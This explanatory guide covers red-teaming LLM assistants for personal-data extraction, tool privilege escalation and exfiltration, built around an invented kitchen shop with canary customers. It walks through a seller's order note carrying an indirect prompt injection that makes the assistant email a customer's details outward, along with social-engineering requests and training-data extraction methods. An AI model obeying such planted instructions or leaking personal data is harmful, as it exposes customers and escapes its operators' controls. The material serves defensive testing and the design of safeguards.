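# Testing LLM applications for personal data extraction, unauthorised tool use and data leaks through tool outputs

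## The assistant under test and the ways it can respond

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. An LLM application, or assistant, is a product that combines such a model with instructions, data sources, filters and tools. Many assistants hold personal data, also called personally identifiable information (PII), which is any information that identifies a person or could be linked to one. Many can also use their tools to query databases, move money or send messages.

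Makers of assistants therefore attack their own products before and after release. In a test for PII extraction, the tester tries to make the assistant reveal personal data to someone with no right to it. In a test for tool privilege escalation, the tester tries to make it use a tool, or reach a record, beyond what the current user or task allows. Testers also look for exfiltration through tool outputs, where data reaches an outsider because of something a tool returned. OWASP (2026), the current top-ten list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gives the formal risk categories.

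### A shop with invented customers

In this example, an online shop that sells kitchen equipment runs a support assistant with three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The testers have filled the customer database with invented people, including Hanne Vos and Derek Pruitt. Each entry doubles as a canary record. If Hanne's address appears in Derek's chat or a stranger's inbox, data has leaked, but no real customer has been harmed. The shop also carries goods from outside sellers, who can attach a note to an order, for instance about a late delivery.

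The set-up resembles the first worked case in EDPB (2025), a privacy-risk guide from the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts. In that case, a kitchen-equipment company connects a chatbot to its customer records so that people don't have to type in their details again, which gives the model access to personal data.

Suppose Hanne logs in, writes that her casserole dish never came, and asks for her money back. OpenAI, in *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange between application and model into five steps. In the shop they go like this:

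1. The application sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers. At this point the context holds the shop's instructions, descriptions of the three tools and Hanne's message. It already contains personal data: her name and email address from the login, plus whatever she typed.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to look up order 4417. Nothing has happened yet, though the order number itself points to a person.
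3. The shop's own code runs the lookup. The database returns the full order record, with Hanne's address, her phone number, what she bought and the seller's note.
4. The application sends all of this back to the model, the earlier text together with the tool output. The whole record now sits in the context, including fields that the request did not need. If another company hosts the model, the record has also left the shop's servers.
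5. The model either answers or makes another tool call. Here it calls the refund tool, then the email tool, and then tells Hanne that the money is on its way. The confirmation email and the answer each carry some of her data out of the system.

Logs may hold another copy of everything in that list. The EDPB guide warns that monitoring logs can retain user interactions and can themselves leak.

### Three failures

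Derek, logged in as himself, asks where Hanne lives, and the assistant tells him. This is PII extraction, and the address could have come from either of two layers described in *LLM red teaming*, the documentation for the testing tool Promptfoo. If the shop trained its model further on old support chats, the model may have memorised the address and be able to reproduce it without a tool call, which is a leak at the model layer. If a lookup put the address into the context, the leak is at the application layer. The application-layer leak is easier to fix, because the shop can change the lookup's output in an afternoon but cannot easily remove an address from a trained model.

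Data in the context is often easy to extract. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute, gives the example of a model that should only summarise database rows but reproduces them word for word when a user asks. Data can also leak without an attacker. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, a user receives somebody else's personal data because the application did not remove it from the response.

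Tool privilege escalation occurs when Derek gets the assistant to make a tool call he isn't authorised to request. He may be allowed to use the tool, but not to refund or even look up Hanne's order. Or the tool itself may be off limits, such as one for refunds above a certain amount, which the shop reserves for staff. If the lookup works and the model then gives Derek the address, he has achieved both escalation and extraction. Testers do well to count the two separately, because the model can fetch the address without revealing it.

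A tool output can cause a data leak whether or not it contains an instruction to the model. Suppose Hanne asks for a delivery date, the lookup returns her entire record, and the model copies her phone number into a message that also goes to the seller. The tool output exposed the data directly, with no instruction to the model, and this could happen without an attacker. Now suppose a seller has added a sentence to the order note instructing the model to email the customer's details to an outside address. Hanne asks about her dish, the lookup returns the note with everything else, and the model follows the instruction and sends her details out through the email tool.

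A tester can find direct exposure by comparing what each tool returns with what the task needed. To find exposure caused by an injected instruction, the tester has to plant a harmless one and monitor every channel through which data can leave the system. A shorter order record helps in both cases because the model cannot send data it never received, but stopping the seller's email requires a check on where emails may be sent.

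### Why a note on an order can work as an instruction

The seller's note is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. NIST separates direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, as when Derek types something into the chat that leads the model to set aside the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a document or an order note, and doesn't need to use the assistant. The victim is then often the user, such as Hanne, who only asked about a casserole dish.

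In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This works because a model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The shop's rules, the tool descriptions, Hanne's question and the seller's note are all in that sequence. Developers can put labels around the note, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise says in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current designs generally have to merge trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

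David C's title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will.

A model will not necessarily act on instructions it reads in a note. Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above other text, they mark outside content as data, and they run detectors for injected instructions. These measures can make injection rarer but can't guarantee its absence, which is a concern when a tool can move money. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that practitioners had ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list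 for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges uses for their own ends. The assistant can issue refunds and write to customers in the shop's name, which the seller cannot do. On this view, a designer should ask how bad it would be if the seller held the tools directly. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, the assistant could no longer refund anybody once it had read a seller's note, so the shop would probably have to keep such notes out of the context or give them to a separate model that has no tools.

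### Five responses

When an attack arrives, five things can happen that count as a response. They differ in who acts and at what moment.

| Response | Who or what acts | When | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model | While it writes an answer or chooses a tool call | The model declines to give Derek an address |
| Blocking | Software outside the model | Before a message or tool call goes through | Code rejects a refund on an order that is not Derek's |
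| Redaction | Software that edits the text | Before text enters the context, the answer or the log | Code masks the phone number in the order record |
| Alerting | Monitoring software, then a person | Once something looks wrong | Staff get a message after a run of rejected lookups |
| Logging | The application | Throughout | The application stores each tool call, who asked for it and the result |

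Refusal depends on the model. A model can decline a request that nobody wrote a rule for, but refusal is not reliable enough to be the only defence. OWASP notes that the model may not follow restrictions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and that prompt injection can bypass them. In the example of the seller's note, the note has already misled the model that would have to refuse.

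Blocking happens between steps 2 and 3, after the model has requested an action and before the shop's code carries it out, so it does not depend on the model behaving correctly. A policy check, meaning a rule that software evaluates outside the model, can compare the owner of the order with the customer who logged in. The refund on Hanne's order then fails, whatever Derek has persuaded the model to do. OpenAI recommends a simpler measure, though to reduce the model's work rather than to improve security. If the application already knows the order number, the code should supply it to the refund tool instead of having the model provide it. The model then cannot select the wrong order, provided that the code took the number from the customer's own orders.

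A block stops only what its rule covers, so an ownership check won't stop a note that gets Hanne's own order refunded twice. Some blocking software also uses a language model to sort safe messages from harmful ones. NIST cautions that attackers can fool these detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. David C is wary of filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword, and prefers fixed rules that limit what the system can do.

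Redaction lets the assistant continue a task with less personal data. OWASP lists pattern matching as one redaction technique. It suits card numbers and email addresses, which have a regular format, but not a sentence that places Hanne in the flat above a particular bakery. Where the redaction happens may matter more than how. If code removes a phone number from the tool output before it enters the context, the model can't reveal the number from that output. If a filter only checks the final answer, the model can still send the number through the email tool.

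Alerting and logging don't prevent anything by themselves. They help if somebody can suspend an account or switch off a tool in time. There is often some time, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. David C recommends watching failed tool calls for this reason, and also recommends keeping logs that may include the model's full input and output. That advice conflicts with the EDPB guide's concern about logs as a store of personal data. Masking sensitive fields before they are logged is one way to address both, so that the log shows who looked up order 4417 and when, but not the address.

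A tester needs those logs as well, because different events can look identical in the chat. If Derek sees a polite apology, the model may have declined at once, code may have rejected the lookup, or the model may have fetched Hanne's record and then declined to reveal it.

### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Testers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden outcome. If 3 attempts out of 300 get Hanne's address, the rate is 1%. Even a rate this low is a risk, because attackers can try again. A model's output varies from run to run, as CAISI points out, so the same message may fail once and work later.

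Write p for the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a probability of success of p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and about 63% in a hundred. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a 98% chance for 392 attempts at the same p.

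The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defences and changes the attack in response, gets better with practice, so the formula gives too low a figure. Measured rates from red-team campaigns can help estimate how much too low. A shop that locks an account after five rejected lookups limits k without changing the model. The formula is of little use for an ownership check in ordinary code, because the check will keep rejecting an identical request however often it is repeated, while anyone who finds a hole in the rule will get through every time.

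It is often unclear what published success rates count. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many are the share of goals met, where a goal may count as met if any one of several tries worked. In one comparison of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to break its safety rules), a method with 392 responses per goal scored 89%, while a method with one response per goal scored 31%. These rates measure different things, so nobody can tell from them which method is better.

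A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and an automatic judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge more often counts failures as successes on the first system and misses successes on the second. The shop can check its database for a refund on Hanne's order, which is easier than judging whether a reply is harmful. Detecting a leak of her address is harder, because a search for the exact text will miss a version that the model has translated or reworded, so a person still has to read some of the transcripts.

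## How published standards define the tests and the expected responses

The standards that testers cite mostly define risks. Each entry describes something that should not happen, and a team has to work out what an attempt to cause it would look like in its own product and how the product should respond.

OWASP publishes two such lists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, now in its 2026 edition, treats the model as a component of an application. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, treats the model as an actor that calls tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the new edition, reports that OWASP itself says neither list covers everything. The shop needs both because its assistant answers questions and moves money.

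### Disclosure and hidden context

Sensitive information disclosure is second on OWASP's LLM list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition applies when a system that includes an LLM exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. PII extraction is only part of this category. OWASP's 2025 entry already grouped personal data with health records, security credentials, legal documents and a company's private training methods. Telling Derek what the shop pays its supplier for a casserole dish would count, even though that information identifies nobody. A team can therefore test this category at length without learning much about whether the assistant exposes personal data.

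The word "channel" widens the category further. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, lists channels besides the answer text, including tool-call arguments, the model's written reasoning, retrieved text, logs and the timing of replies. Suppose the shop adds a courier's tracking tool and the model includes Hanne's phone number in its request to the courier. The chat shows only a delivery date, so a tester who reads only the answers would pass the assistant, even though it sent her number to a company that didn't need it.

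Hidden context exposure, eighth on the list, replaces the 2025 entry on system prompt leakage. It covers anything in the context that the developers did not intend users to see, including the system prompt, retrieved policy text and the tool schemas (the formal descriptions of each tool and its parameters). Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". Under that advice, a tester who gets the assistant to recite its instructions has not necessarily found a serious fault.

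The severity of exposed instructions depends on what they contain. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from another training company, gives a range from informational, if the context holds no secrets or security logic, to critical, if it holds credentials or the application relies on its secrecy to decide who may do what. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, a support chatbot's instructions contain internal codes for customer tiers, and anyone who extracts them can pose as a premium customer. The application should read the customer's tier from the account database instead of relying on better-hidden codes. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the OWASP project, likewise reports that hidden context should not be the only control on authorisation.

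The two categories overlap. A password in the system prompt is both hidden context and sensitive information. The shop would do best to count leaks of personal data as PII extraction and to record leaked instructions separately, because they make other attacks easier. A leaked tool schema, for instance, contains no customer data but gives Derek the names of the tools worth attacking.

### Excessive agency, tool misuse and privilege abuse

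Excessive agency is the entry on OWASP's LLM list closest to tool privilege escalation, which has no entry of its own on either OWASP list. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026, but its definition seems to have changed little. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, and Infosecurity Magazine gives almost the same words for the new edition. The 2025 entry adds that it doesn't matter whether an attacker caused the malfunction or the model made something up, so a refund on the wrong order counts even if the model only misread a number.

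OWASP traces the problem to three root causes, each of which the shop could have:

- Excessive functionality: the order lookup tool can also change delivery addresses, which no support task requires.
- Excessive permissions: the lookup tool connects to the database with an account that can read and edit every customer's record.
- Excessive autonomy: the assistant can issue a refund of any size without a person's approval.

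A tester can find all of these by reading the tool schemas and checking the database accounts, before sending the assistant any messages. Tool privilege escalation is an event that might never happen, even if the shop has the weakness for a year. A design review finds the weakness and an attack test estimates how easily somebody could exploit it, so both are needed even if one gives a good result.

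OWASP's recommended measures for excessive agency mostly act outside the model. In 2026 they include giving the assistant fewer tools, with narrower functions and fewer permissions. The 2025 entry also recommends running each tool with the current user's rights, asking a person to approve consequential actions, and "complete mediation", which means that the system receiving requests checks each one against its own rules. In the shop, the order database rather than the model would determine whether Derek may see order 4417, so the expected response to an unauthorised request is that the database blocks it.

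The agentic list has two entries on tools. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises tool misuse and exploitation as misusing legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. It summarises identity and privilege abuse as exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or role chains to gain unauthorised access or take unauthorised actions. Members of Microsoft's AI red team, its in-house group of attackers, helped review the list before publication.

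If a seller's note gets the assistant to email Hanne's details to an outsider, that is tool misuse, because the assistant is allowed to look up her order and to send emails, and the harm comes from combining the two. If Derek gets Hanne's record because the lookup tool runs under an account that can read every customer's record, that is identity and privilege abuse. Tool privilege escalation, as the shop tests it, mostly falls under identity and privilege abuse, but it can fall under both categories when an instruction in a tool output leads the model to use rights that the current customer lacks.

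Exfiltration through tool outputs is harder to classify. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who are among the leaders of OWASP's work on agents, put hidden prompts that made assistants silently exfiltrate data under a third entry, agent goal hijack. A tester could therefore label the seller's note as goal hijack by its cause, tool misuse by its method, or sensitive information disclosure by its result. Improper output handling, tenth on the LLM list, could also apply, because it includes chat windows that automatically load outside resources mentioned in an answer and so can carry data out. If a company allows only one label per finding, its totals for each category will depend on who does the labelling.

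The 2026 edition does include a check for this kind of leak. HackerDNA reports that OWASP cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The shop's assistant has all three, through the order records, the sellers' notes and the email tool. Removing any one of them closes the most damaging route. If the assistant could no longer send emails, for example, the note might still mislead the model, but the model would have one fewer way to send out Hanne's address. The shop would then have to make sure that the address couldn't leak through another tool or the chat window.

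### How NIST and MITRE divide the same attacks

OWASP maps its ten LLM risks to nine outside frameworks in an appendix with fixed version numbers. Invicti's list of the nine includes MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks. A team that reports in that taxonomy's terms therefore won't find a mapping to them in the appendix.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on generative models largely by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service, corrupt what it does, obtain private information or use the model for something forbidden. PII extraction is a privacy attack, whether the address came from training data or from the context. The seller's note, which uses indirect injection, is also a privacy attack, so NIST groups two things that the shop tests separately. Derek's refund on Hanne's order probably fits best as an integrity attack, since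 the system does something its makers didn't intend, but the taxonomy has no separate class for users who exceed their rights. It doesn't cover the accidental leak of Hanne's phone number to the seller, because nobody attacked the system, but OWASP's categories do.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, is organised by the stages of an attack. Its tactics are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, gaining privileges or exfiltrating data, and each tactic has a list of techniques for achieving it. The seller's attack falls under several entries, starting with prompt injection, followed by a tool call and then exfiltration. ATLAS is closer to the shop's tests than NIST is because it has separate tactics for privilege escalation and exfiltration. It also lists data leakage by a language model as a technique, which covers personal data and other kinds of data.

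The two approaches record a partly successful attack differently. Suppose the model follows the seller's note and requests the email, but a policy check blocks it. An ATLAS-style record would show that the injection succeeded and the exfiltration failed, so the shop can see that one layer is weak and another worked. A classification by aim would list only a failed privacy attack. That shorter record will suit a manager who wants to know whether customers lost anything, but the engineer who has to repair the system will want the stages.

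### From a category to a test

Testing tools divide these categories into individual tests. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities*, an index of the tool's automated tests, lists four for PII: direct exposure, exposure through an API (an interface through which programs exchange data) or a database, exposure of session data, and exposure through social engineering (deceiving somebody into giving up information). In the shop, Derek might ask directly for Hanne's address. The assistant might return too much from the order database or reveal something from a stored session. Derek might also claim to be Hanne's brother, waiting to collect a parcel.

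These need separate results because different defences handle them. Masking the phone number in the order record doesn't protect a number that Hanne typed into the chat. An ownership check blocks Derek's lookup whatever he says about the parcel, but if the check is left to the model's judgement, the model might allow the lookup because of his story. Promptfoo also lists a cross-session test, which looks for information passing between unrelated sessions. The shop can run it by having Hanne mention an invented detail and then searching for that detail in Derek's chat.

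For tools, Promptfoo has a privilege escalation test, which checks for broken function-level authorisation. It also has an unauthorised data access test, which checks for broken object-level authorisation. The names of both flaws come from the security of ordinary web services.

Function-level authorisation determines whether a user may use a tool at all. If Derek, logged in as a customer, gets the assistant to call the staff-only tool for large refunds and the refund goes through, function-level authorisation is broken, even if the order is his own.

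Object-level authorisation determines whether a user may use the tool on a particular record. Derek may use the lookup tool, but if it gives him Hanne's order, object-level authorisation is broken.

Four tool calls make a minimal set of cases for the shop:

| Who is logged in | Tool call | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Derek | Look up Derek's order | The lookup runs |
| Derek | Look up Hanne's order | Software blocks it (object level) |
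| Derek | Large refund on Derek's order | Software blocks it (function level) |
| Authorised staff member | Large refund on Derek's order | The refund runs |

The tests include permitted cases because a crashed lookup tool rejects every request, and would get a perfect score if the tests only covered requests that should be rejected. The tester also has to check the database, because a model can generate a refund confirmation without making the refund.

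Promptfoo notes that a chatbot that serves a single customer organisation and has no separate user roles can't have broken access control of this kind. Test results for such a product should say "not applicable", because a pass may lead readers to credit it with a defence it doesn't have.

Correct authorisation for both the tool and the record still leaves gaps besides the duplicate refund. When the seller's note triggers an email, the tool and the record may both be authorised but the recipient wrong. Promptfoo describes its data exfiltration test for agents in terms of instructions planted in web content. The shop receives outside text in order notes, so its testers would need to plant a harmless instruction there. For an accidental leak, which involves no planted instruction, the test for PII in APIs and databases is probably the closest match.

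### Microsoft's eight checkpoints

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification covers where in an assistant such checks should run. It is an open specification with working software and is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft argues that traditional access control can decide whether a credential may reach a resource but does not account for what the assistant has already read. In its example, an assistant may use a Slack credential to post a meeting summary, but this is no longer acceptable once the assistant has opened a confidential document.

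The specification has eight checkpoints. At each one the host, meaning the application that runs the assistant, sends a snapshot of the current situation to the policy software and receives a verdict. Here is how they might work when Hanne asks for a delivery date and a seller has planted an instruction in the order note:

1. Agent start-up. The policy checks the configuration, for instance that the assistant has only its three expected tools.
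2. Input. The policy inspects Hanne's question and finds nothing wrong with it.
3. Before the model call. The policy inspects the whole context that the model is about to read.
4. After the model call. The model has asked for a lookup, and the policy inspects that response before the host acts on it.
5. Before the tool call. The policy sees the tool's name and parameters, compares the order's owner with Hanne's login and allows the lookup.
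6. After the tool call. The order record has come back but the model hasn't read it. The policy can remove the phone number here, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can flag the seller's note.
7. Output. The policy inspects the final answer before it leaves the assistant.
8. Agent shutdown. The policy evaluates the end of the session for logging and audit.

If the classifier misses the note and the model then generates a request to email Hanne's details to an outsider, that request has to pass through the fourth and fifth checkpoints again, where a rule about recipients can stop it. Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the organisation. The shop couldn't copy that rule, because all its customers are outside the organisation. It would need a rule that the recipient's address match the one on the logged-in customer's account,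 and the host would have to include the account address in the snapshot.

Microsoft's documentation page *Agent Control Specification* defines each verdict by what the host must do. The host may go ahead on "allow" or "warn", but on "warn" it also records or displays a warning. On "deny" it must block the action. On "escalate" it must send the action to an approval system, or block it if there isn't one. Redaction was originally a separate effect that accompanied a verdict. The version in Microsoft's toolkit replaces such effects with a fifth verdict, "transform", under which the host uses edited text instead of the original. That version is a public preview, so details may change.

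These verdicts match the shop's responses fairly well. Deny corresponds to blocking, transform can carry out redaction, and warn or escalate can notify a person if the shop connects them to something that sends notifications. Refusal has no matching verdict because it happens inside the model. The shop should be careful with warn, because it lets the action proceed. That may be acceptable for an odd-looking lookup of a customer's own order, but a warning about a refund would probably arrive after the money has gone.

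The policy software is also fail-closed, so an error leads to a block. If a policy crashes while checking who owns an order, the verdict is deny, which stops Hanne's legitimate refund as well as Derek's attempt. The shop accepts some inconvenience to honest customers to avoid paying out while the check is down. This protection only covers errors in the policy software itself, so it doesn't help if the host never calls a checkpoint, ignores the verdict or has a badly written rule.

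The policy software keeps no memory between calls, so the host must also include everything a rule depends on in the snapshot. A rule against duplicate refunds will fail if the snapshot leaves out the first refund. Microsoft describes the verdicts as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, but those inputs can include the output of a classifier or another language model, which may vary even when the rule stays the same.

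By default, the software's own records include decisions, reason codes and policy names, but leave out raw prompts, tool arguments, model outputs and personal data. This partly resolves the conflict between keeping detailed logs and protecting privacy. However, an investigator could see that a policy denied a lookup but not whose order it was for. To link the denial to the order, the shop would have to keep an internal order number elsewhere, with restricted access.

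OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is a different document with the same abbreviation, so a supplier who claims to support "ACS" should say which one they mean. It defines how agent platforms should provide hooks (points where outside software can step in) and how safety policies can act through them. OWASP (2026) announced in September that its generative AI security project had received the standard as a donation. Its decisions are allow, deny and modify. Modify is close to Microsoft's transform, but there is no counterpart to warn or escalate, so a team using the standard would have to arrange alerts and human approval some other way.

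### Matching responses to the tests

OWASP's advice for 2026, as Invicti quotes it, is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. That suggests relying on software outside the model for any decision that can be reduced to a rule. In the table below, the first response should normally stop the attempt, and the backstop limits the damage if it doesn't. A dagger marks a cell based on published guidance.

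| Test | Forbidden outcome | First response | Backstop | What should raise an alert | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII extraction | Personal data reaches somebody with no right to it, through any channel† | The model refuses | Software redacts the answer before it leaves† | Another customer's details in an outgoing answer | Records read, fields redacted, recipient of the answer |
| Tool privilege escalation | A tool runs for a user who may not use it, or on a record that the user may not reach† | A policy check blocks the tool call† | The database rejects the request because the tool has only the customer's rights† | Failed tool calls, especially a run of them from one account† | User, tool, internal record number, verdict and reason |
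| Exfiltration through tool outputs | Data from a tool output reaches an unauthorised party | A policy check blocks the recipient† | Software removes unneeded fields before the model reads the tool output† | Any attempt to send customer data to an address not on the account | Source of the tool output, destination, verdict and reason |

The PII extraction outcome narrows OWASP's definition of sensitive information disclosure to personal data, and the escalation outcome combines Promptfoo's two authorisation tests. The checks before a tool call and the redaction of answers and tool outputs come from Microsoft's specification. The database's refusal follows OWASP's 2025 advice on excessive agency, and the alert on failed tool calls follows David C's advice. The unmarked cells and the choice of which response comes first are inferences from the shop example, but the verdicts and reasons in the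 last column match fields that Microsoft's software records.

Refusal comes first only for PII extraction, and even there the choice is debatable. If Derek asks for an address that the model memorised in training, there is no tool call for software to block, so the only possible responses are the model's refusal and a filter on the answer. If the address would have to come from the order database, the escalation row also applies, and the ownership check should stop the lookup before the model has anything to refuse. A tester should therefore record where the data came from before deciding which response failed.

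The alerts need different thresholds. A customer may mistype an order number, so one failed lookup means little, and staff who received a message about each would soon ignore them. An attempt to send Hanne's record to an address that isn't on her account has few innocent explanations, so a single attempt justifies waking somebody up. No standard supplies these thresholds, so the shop would have to set them from its own traffic.

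A standard can't show that any of these responses works. Microsoft runs conformance tests that check whether different versions of its software return identical verdicts on the same snapshots. Passing them is useful to a company that moves an assistant from one programming language to another, but both versions can apply the same bad rule. OWASP bases its ranking on practitioners' votes and incident records, which help show what deserves attention but don't measure how often a given check stops an attack.

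Two shops could fill in the table identically and get different results. Both put an ownership check before every lookup, so both could truthfully report a policy check at the fifth checkpoint. One shop takes the customer's identity from the login, which Derek can't change by talking to the assistant. The other takes it from the tool call that the model wrote, so Derek only has to convince the model that he is Hanne. The difference would show up only when somebody logged in as Derek and tried to get Hanne's order.

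## Experiments on extracting personal data

An ownership check protects the order database, but not an address that the model learned in training. Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model (trained a finished model further) on three years of support chats, several of which contain Hanne's address. The shop needs to find out whether Derek could get the address from the model. It also needs to know what the assistant does with personal data that a lookup, a retrieved document or a stored memory puts into the context. Researchers test these two risks in different ways, and the work on training data is older and has produced firmer numbers.

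### Memorisation and exposure

A model has memorised a text from its training data if it can reproduce that text, and extraction means getting it to do so. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A text is discoverably memorised if the model produces it when a tester supplies the words that came before it in training. It is extractably memorised if somebody without access to the training data can write a prompt that produces it. The shop can test for discoverable memorisation because it has the chats. Researchers have usually treated the discoverable rate as an upper limit on what someone without the training data, such as Derek, could extract.

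Some memorisation is harmless or necessary, since a model has to remember how to spell "casserole". Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, concentrate on unintended memorisation, where a model retains details that don't help with its task, such as one person's phone number. Their test uses canary records, but plants them in the training data instead of a live database. For a four-digit door code, it would go like this:

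1. Write a sentence with a gap for the code. There are 10,000 possible codes.
2. Pick one code at random and add the completed sentence to the training data, once or several times.
3. Train the model exactly as for the real product.
4. Compute the probability that the model gives to each of the 10,000 possible sentences, and sort them from most to least likely. The position of the planted code is its rank.

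The exposure of the code is then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, the maximum. At rank 10 the exposure is about 10, and at rank 5,000 it is 1, which is no better than chance. Each additional point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model's probabilities would need to find the code.

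In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted a random nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values and a maximum exposure of about 30. The model rated the planted number most likely, and the next most likely number, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less likely. But choosing the most likely digit at each step would have missed the planted number, because the model's most likely first digit was wrong. A test that only checks generated text can therefore pass a model that has completely memorised the secret.

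The same team tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. They planted word sequences up to 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. Even at the highest count, exposure reached only about 10, too low for their extraction methods to succeed, and very rare sequences showed no measurable memorisation. In a much smaller translation model, four copies of an invented social security number were enough for full memorisation. Two training set-ups could also reach nearly the same accuracy but memorise a planted sequence to very different degrees. A team therefore can't rely on exposure figures from another model, but it may be able to reduce exposure in its own model without making the model worse.

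*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses this measure, comparing the likelihood of a planted code with that of alternatives, because the comparison can reveal slight memorisation when the generated answers reveal none. The shop would have to plant its canaries before training, which it can't do for a model that another company has already trained. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers that case with identifiers that already occur in the training data, so an auditor doesn't have to retrain the model.

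### How many tries extraction takes

Exposure measures how a secret ranks against its alternatives but doesn't measure how likely the assistant is to write it in an answer. To test that, researchers usually give the model the start of a training text and generate one continuation, always taking the most likely next token. Deployed assistants generally choose at random among several likely tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

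Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, build the extra draws into the definition. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent tries produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. If q is the chance that a single try succeeds, the repeated-attempt formula from the first section rearranges to

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

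In one of their examples q is 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six tries on average. Four tries give slightly better than even odds, and 14 give a 90% chance. The usual test had missed this text. It got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, and the continuation diverged from the text from there.

Suppose q is 0.1% for Hanne's address in the shop example. Derek would then need 693 tries for an even chance of getting it. The lock after five rejected lookups wouldn't slow him down, because the model can output a memorised address without a lookup. The shop would need a separate limit on the number of messages.

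Hayes and colleagues applied their measure to 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail is public and appears in the training data of many open models. For Pythia 2.8B, a research model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the usual test extracted 1.3% of the texts. With enough tries, the rate rose to 9.04%. The usual test can also overstate the danger from an attacker with few tries. If a text counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, the attacker needs more than 17 tries to reach 1.3% under the new measure.

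With so many tries, a model might produce some of the texts by luck, so the team ran the same measurement on 10,000 emails that the model had not trained on. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 tries, the rate was 0.3% for the unseen emails and 4.4% for the training emails, so luck explains little of the result. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, has since adopted the (n, p) measure. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for n and p, because a rate that is acceptable for stock phrases may not be acceptable for phone numbers.

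### Extraction studies from 2020 to 2023

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that extraction worked on a large general model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated text with the model, used statistical signs of memorisation to select 1,800 candidates, and searched the web for matches. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data, and 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private people. The proportion of memorised candidates, about a third, does not measure how often GPT-2 leaks training data, because the team selected text that looked memorised.

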